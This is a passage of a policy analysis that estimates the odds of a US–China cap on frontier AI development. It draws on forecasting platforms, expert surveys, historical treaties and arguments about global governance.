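The first figure is probably too high, because the American government opposes global limits. If that figure were 20 percent, the total without a shock would fall to 1.8 percent. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons suggest that two governments that want a deal may not reach one. Falling costs make it hard for a deal to cover enough of the technology.

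The naval treaty is encouraging evidence about compliance, but the Soviet germ weapons programme is discouraging. Finke considers a treaty whose members can't shut down one another's AI projects, so great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is most valuable to a country that needs to trade with others, and Finke is unsure whether a country with advanced AI would still need to.

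A shock would help most with the first two steps, raising their combined probability from 25 to 63 percent. The combined probability of the other three would rise only from 18 to 29 percent, because fear doesn't make hidden chips easier to find or stop costs from falling.

How likely is a shock? The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. That makes the chance by 2035 about 31 percent. Weighting the two columns accordingly gives

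0.31 × 18.5% + 0.69 × 4.5% ≈ 9%.

This is probably too high. An accident that killed 50 people might not change either government's policy, and one in 2034 would leave little time to negotiate. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, and a cyberattack could worsen the rivalry.

### How can multiplying steps mislead?

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 percent chance of surviving each one, and so about a 2 percent chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it the following year.

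Calculations like this often go wrong because the steps are correlated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be friendly or hostile to cooperation. The five steps towards a cap have chances of 80, 80, 80, 90 and 90 percent in a friendly world, and 20, 20, 20, 30 and 30 percent in a hostile one. Each step's average chance is the same as in the column without a shock, and multiplying those averages gives 4.5 percent. However, all five steps succeed 41 percent of the time in the friendly world and almost never in the hostile one, so the overall chance is 21 percent.

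To avoid this error, a forecaster must estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. If the United States and China had signed a cap that covered most of the technology, their relations would probably be far better than they are now, so compliance would be more likely than it seems today. People find it hard to adjust their estimates enough.

The list also leaves out other routes to success. Matching national laws might hold back development without a treaty, or a coalition might force other countries to accept a cap. If these routes had a combined 5 percent chance of working and were independent of the treaty route, the chance that either they or a treaty worked would be 9.3 percent, about twice the original estimate.

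The overall probability also depends on the number of steps. Five steps at 60 percent each give about 8 percent, but ten give about 0.6 percent. Anyone who divides the same process into more steps has to raise the odds of each one, or the overall probability will fall even though the process hasn't changed.

Ignoring the steps is also risky, because after a frightening accident people may assume that signing a treaty has solved the problem. The steps are most useful for showing which part of a plan is weakest.

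### What do forecasters expect?

Forecasters have considered several versions of the question. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers the signing of a treaty, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers membership in one. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires real enforcement, while an entry in *AI singularity props* requires only a signed agreement between governments that include the United States and China.

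| What would have to happen | Deadline | Chance | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development (Metaculus) | 2030 | 35% | 19 | January 2025 |
| The same (Metaculus) | 2030 | 26% | 26 | Autumn 2025 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty (Metaculus) | 2030 | 20% | – | October 2024 |
| The same (Metaculus) | 2030 | 19% | – | July 2025 |
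| The same (Metaculus) | 2030 | 16% | 22 | Autumn 2025 |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | 9% | 144 | June 2026 |
| US, China and perhaps others sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research to reduce extinction risk (Manifold) | Before 2027 | 6% | – | March 2026 |
| Governments adopt an enforced moratorium on frontier AGI (Manifold) | Before 2034 | 23% | 9 | March 2026 |

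Small differences in wording explain some of the gaps. A country that signs a treaty may never ratify it, and in the United States ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In autumn 2025 the forecasts for 2030 were 26 percent for signing and 16 percent for being a party, which implies that about six in ten signed treaties would bind both countries by then. This ratio is rough because different people may have answered the two questions.

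The treaty questions also count agreements that only monitor AI development, which are much easier to reach than agreements that limit it. This helps explain why the forecast for a limit is lower, at 9 percent. That forecast also has an earlier deadline, and forecasters made it later, when they knew more about the two governments' positions.

Manifold's 23 percent for an enforced moratorium is harder to reconcile with the rest. It is almost as high as the 25 percent that Metaculus users gave in autumn 2025 for both countries being party to a monitoring treaty by 2035, even though a moratorium is far more demanding. The Manifold question can resolve as "yes" without China if an American-led coalition adopts a moratorium and threatens countries that refuse. The market also has only nine traders, so one of them can move the price a long way.

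Expert surveys have similar problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' answers vary substantially with how a question is framed. Their opinions can also change quickly. The median date by which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

The 9 percent forecast is the most useful for judging a cap, because it is recent, concerns limits and comes from the largest group in the table. It covers only the first two steps. Multiplying it by the illustrative no-shock chances for the other three steps gives a 1.6 percent chance of an effective cap from an agreement reached before 2029.

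Forecasters expect more from governments acting alone than from governments acting together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Any one of them could do this without a rival's consent.

### Rough odds for the six futures

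The history and the forecasts support rough odds on which family of futures will best describe the world in 2035. These odds are judgements, and a well-informed person could easily double or halve the smaller ones.

| Family | Odds |
|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 30% |
| Patchwork of national rules | 30% |
| Joint rules on particular uses | 25% |
| Cap agreed by the leading powers | 7% |
| Worldwide regime | 1% |
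| Control by one dominant state | 7% |

The two futures that need an effective cap get 8 percent together, slightly below the 9 percent from the weighted steps.

### An unrestrained race or a patchwork?

The strongest evidence for a race is that both governments want to lead and neither has accepted any limit on how capable its systems may become. Dasdan adds the example of drones in Ukraine. Diplomats had discussed new weapons for years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasts for 2025 exceeded 4.5 million. Russian jamming gave drone makers a reason to add software that could steer a drone to its target without a radio link. The war shows how quickly two sides can automate when each fears defeat, but not whether an agreement on drones would have held, since none existed.

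However, a race with no restraint would be unusual. Governments often restrict frightening technologies at home, and in June 2026 the American government temporarily suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A race becomes more likely if leaders believe the next generation of AI will decide their rivalry, or if a military crisis makes any delay look dangerous.

Governments have usually handled broad technologies through a patchwork of separate policies. They made their own choices about nuclear power and GM crops, and they are doing the same with AI. But AI crosses borders more easily than reactors or crops, and fear of foreign competition can weaken domestic rules.

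Slow progress would favour the patchwork. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, governments will have less reason to negotiate a cap or to race. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Rapid progress makes both a cap and a race more likely, so evidence that AI is improving quickly shouldn't by itself make a forecaster more optimistic or pessimistic about cooperation.

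### Joint rules on particular uses

Civil aviation and the ban on blinding lasers show that rivals can share rules that require little sacrifice. Testing AI systems before their release is a promising candidate for such a rule. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls this the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. It discusses testing models that are trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations and are far more capable than earlier ones.

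Sharing the details of tests would be harder than agreeing to run them. Hatz describes a study by Ding which found that when the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, complex safety technology was harder to share than simple technology. It required close technical work and much more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The United States and China might therefore start by agreeing on what to test for and reporting the results, without exchanging models or test methods.

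Negotiators could also ask for too much. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, to seek some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this would turn a dialogue about reducing risk into something like an arms control negotiation. McGuire's approach could achieve more if it worked, but a failed negotiation might end the exchange of information.

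Joint rules become more likely if both governments can present them at home as practical safety measures, and if companies prefer one set of tests to several. They become less likely if either government sees the tests as a way to inspect or delay its own firms.

### A cap agreed by the leading powers

A cap needs the fewest willing governments of any strict limit on AI, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, already talk to each other. Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School argues for a pact that wouldn't depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too.

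An agreement that doesn't require trust depends more on verification, which is still immature. Finke mentions the idea of giving each member a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any member could halt development by withholding its key. This could make compliance much more likely, but each government would also be letting a rival disable its most important industry. A government might agree only if withholding a key stopped new training runs but not existing services.

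A cap would become more likely if American and Chinese officials jointly tested ways to verify one, or if the United States offered to relax its chip controls in return. Evidence that even the winner of a race could lose control of its AI would help more, because it would give each government its own reason to stop. A shock might also give them that reason, but forecasters aren't confident that it would produce good policy. In autumn 2025, 34 people on Metaculus estimated that if AI killed more than a million people before 2050, there would be a 78 percent chance of an insufficient policy response.

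### A worldwide regime and the vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for a much more powerful kind of global control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies that bring both benefits and harms). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck.

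Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which physicists discovered an easy way to release nuclear energy, using only glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have controlled such common materials, and among billions of people a few would have wanted to destroy a city.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably solve global coordination problems or stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. People's motives also vary so widely that some would act destructively. If the hypothesis is true, the world may need far stronger policing, far stronger global governance or both. To illustrate such policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device that constantly records them.

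Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, and he acknowledges that such powers could help a tyrant. His argument is about what the world may need, so it makes a worldwide regime more likely only if governments are persuaded by it.

The economist Bryan Caplan developed the objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Dictatorships have had to compete with freer and richer countries, whose example can undermine them. A world government that became totalitarian would face no such competition and might last a very long time. AI could add to the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Designers of a worldwide regime therefore can't assume democracies will always run it.

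A worldwide regime could also impose the same mistake on every country. When Europe restricted GM crops, farmers elsewhere kept growing them, so people could compare the results. If every country had adopted the same restrictions, there would have been no comparison to show what benefits they were giving up.

A narrow regime that inspects only large data centres would be far less intrusive than recording everyone's movements, and an end date would limit the danger further. But if Hanson is right about falling costs, a regime that tried to keep old capabilities out of reach would have to expand.

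The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol show that nearly every country can join a treaty once the leading powers support it. But the conditions for leading the world into an AI treaty have worsened. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* includes a scenario where the United States leads the world towards a ban on training runs above about 10<sup>28</sup> operations. In that scenario, China is at least five years behind, and only three groups of companies and the American government can build the most advanced models. Finke estimates that China is actually about seven months behind. A worldwide regime would now almost certainly need Chinese support from the start, so its odds depend heavily on whether the leading powers agree to a cap.

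### Control by one dominant state

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted only four years. Vermeer recounts that a 1946 law forbade sharing the technology for industrial uses, even with allies. But Soviet spies had already penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that leaders of an AI project should expect key ideas to leak even if their security is comparable to the Manhattan Project's.

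AI could break this pattern if the leading system sped up research on its successor, so that a small lead grew quickly. The first country to build superintelligence might then be able to stop everyone else, which the United States could not do in 1949 without a major war. This possibility is the main reason to give dominance 7 percent instead of 1 or 2.

A state would probably need close control over its leading developers before it could use AI in this way. In June 2026, 111 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 23 percent chance that the American government would control an American AI company or project before 2029. Such control would not by itself give the United States a large enough lead to dominate China. Dominance would become more likely if the American lead widened or Chinese firms lost all access to advanced chips, but either change would also give China more reason to act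 before it had lost.
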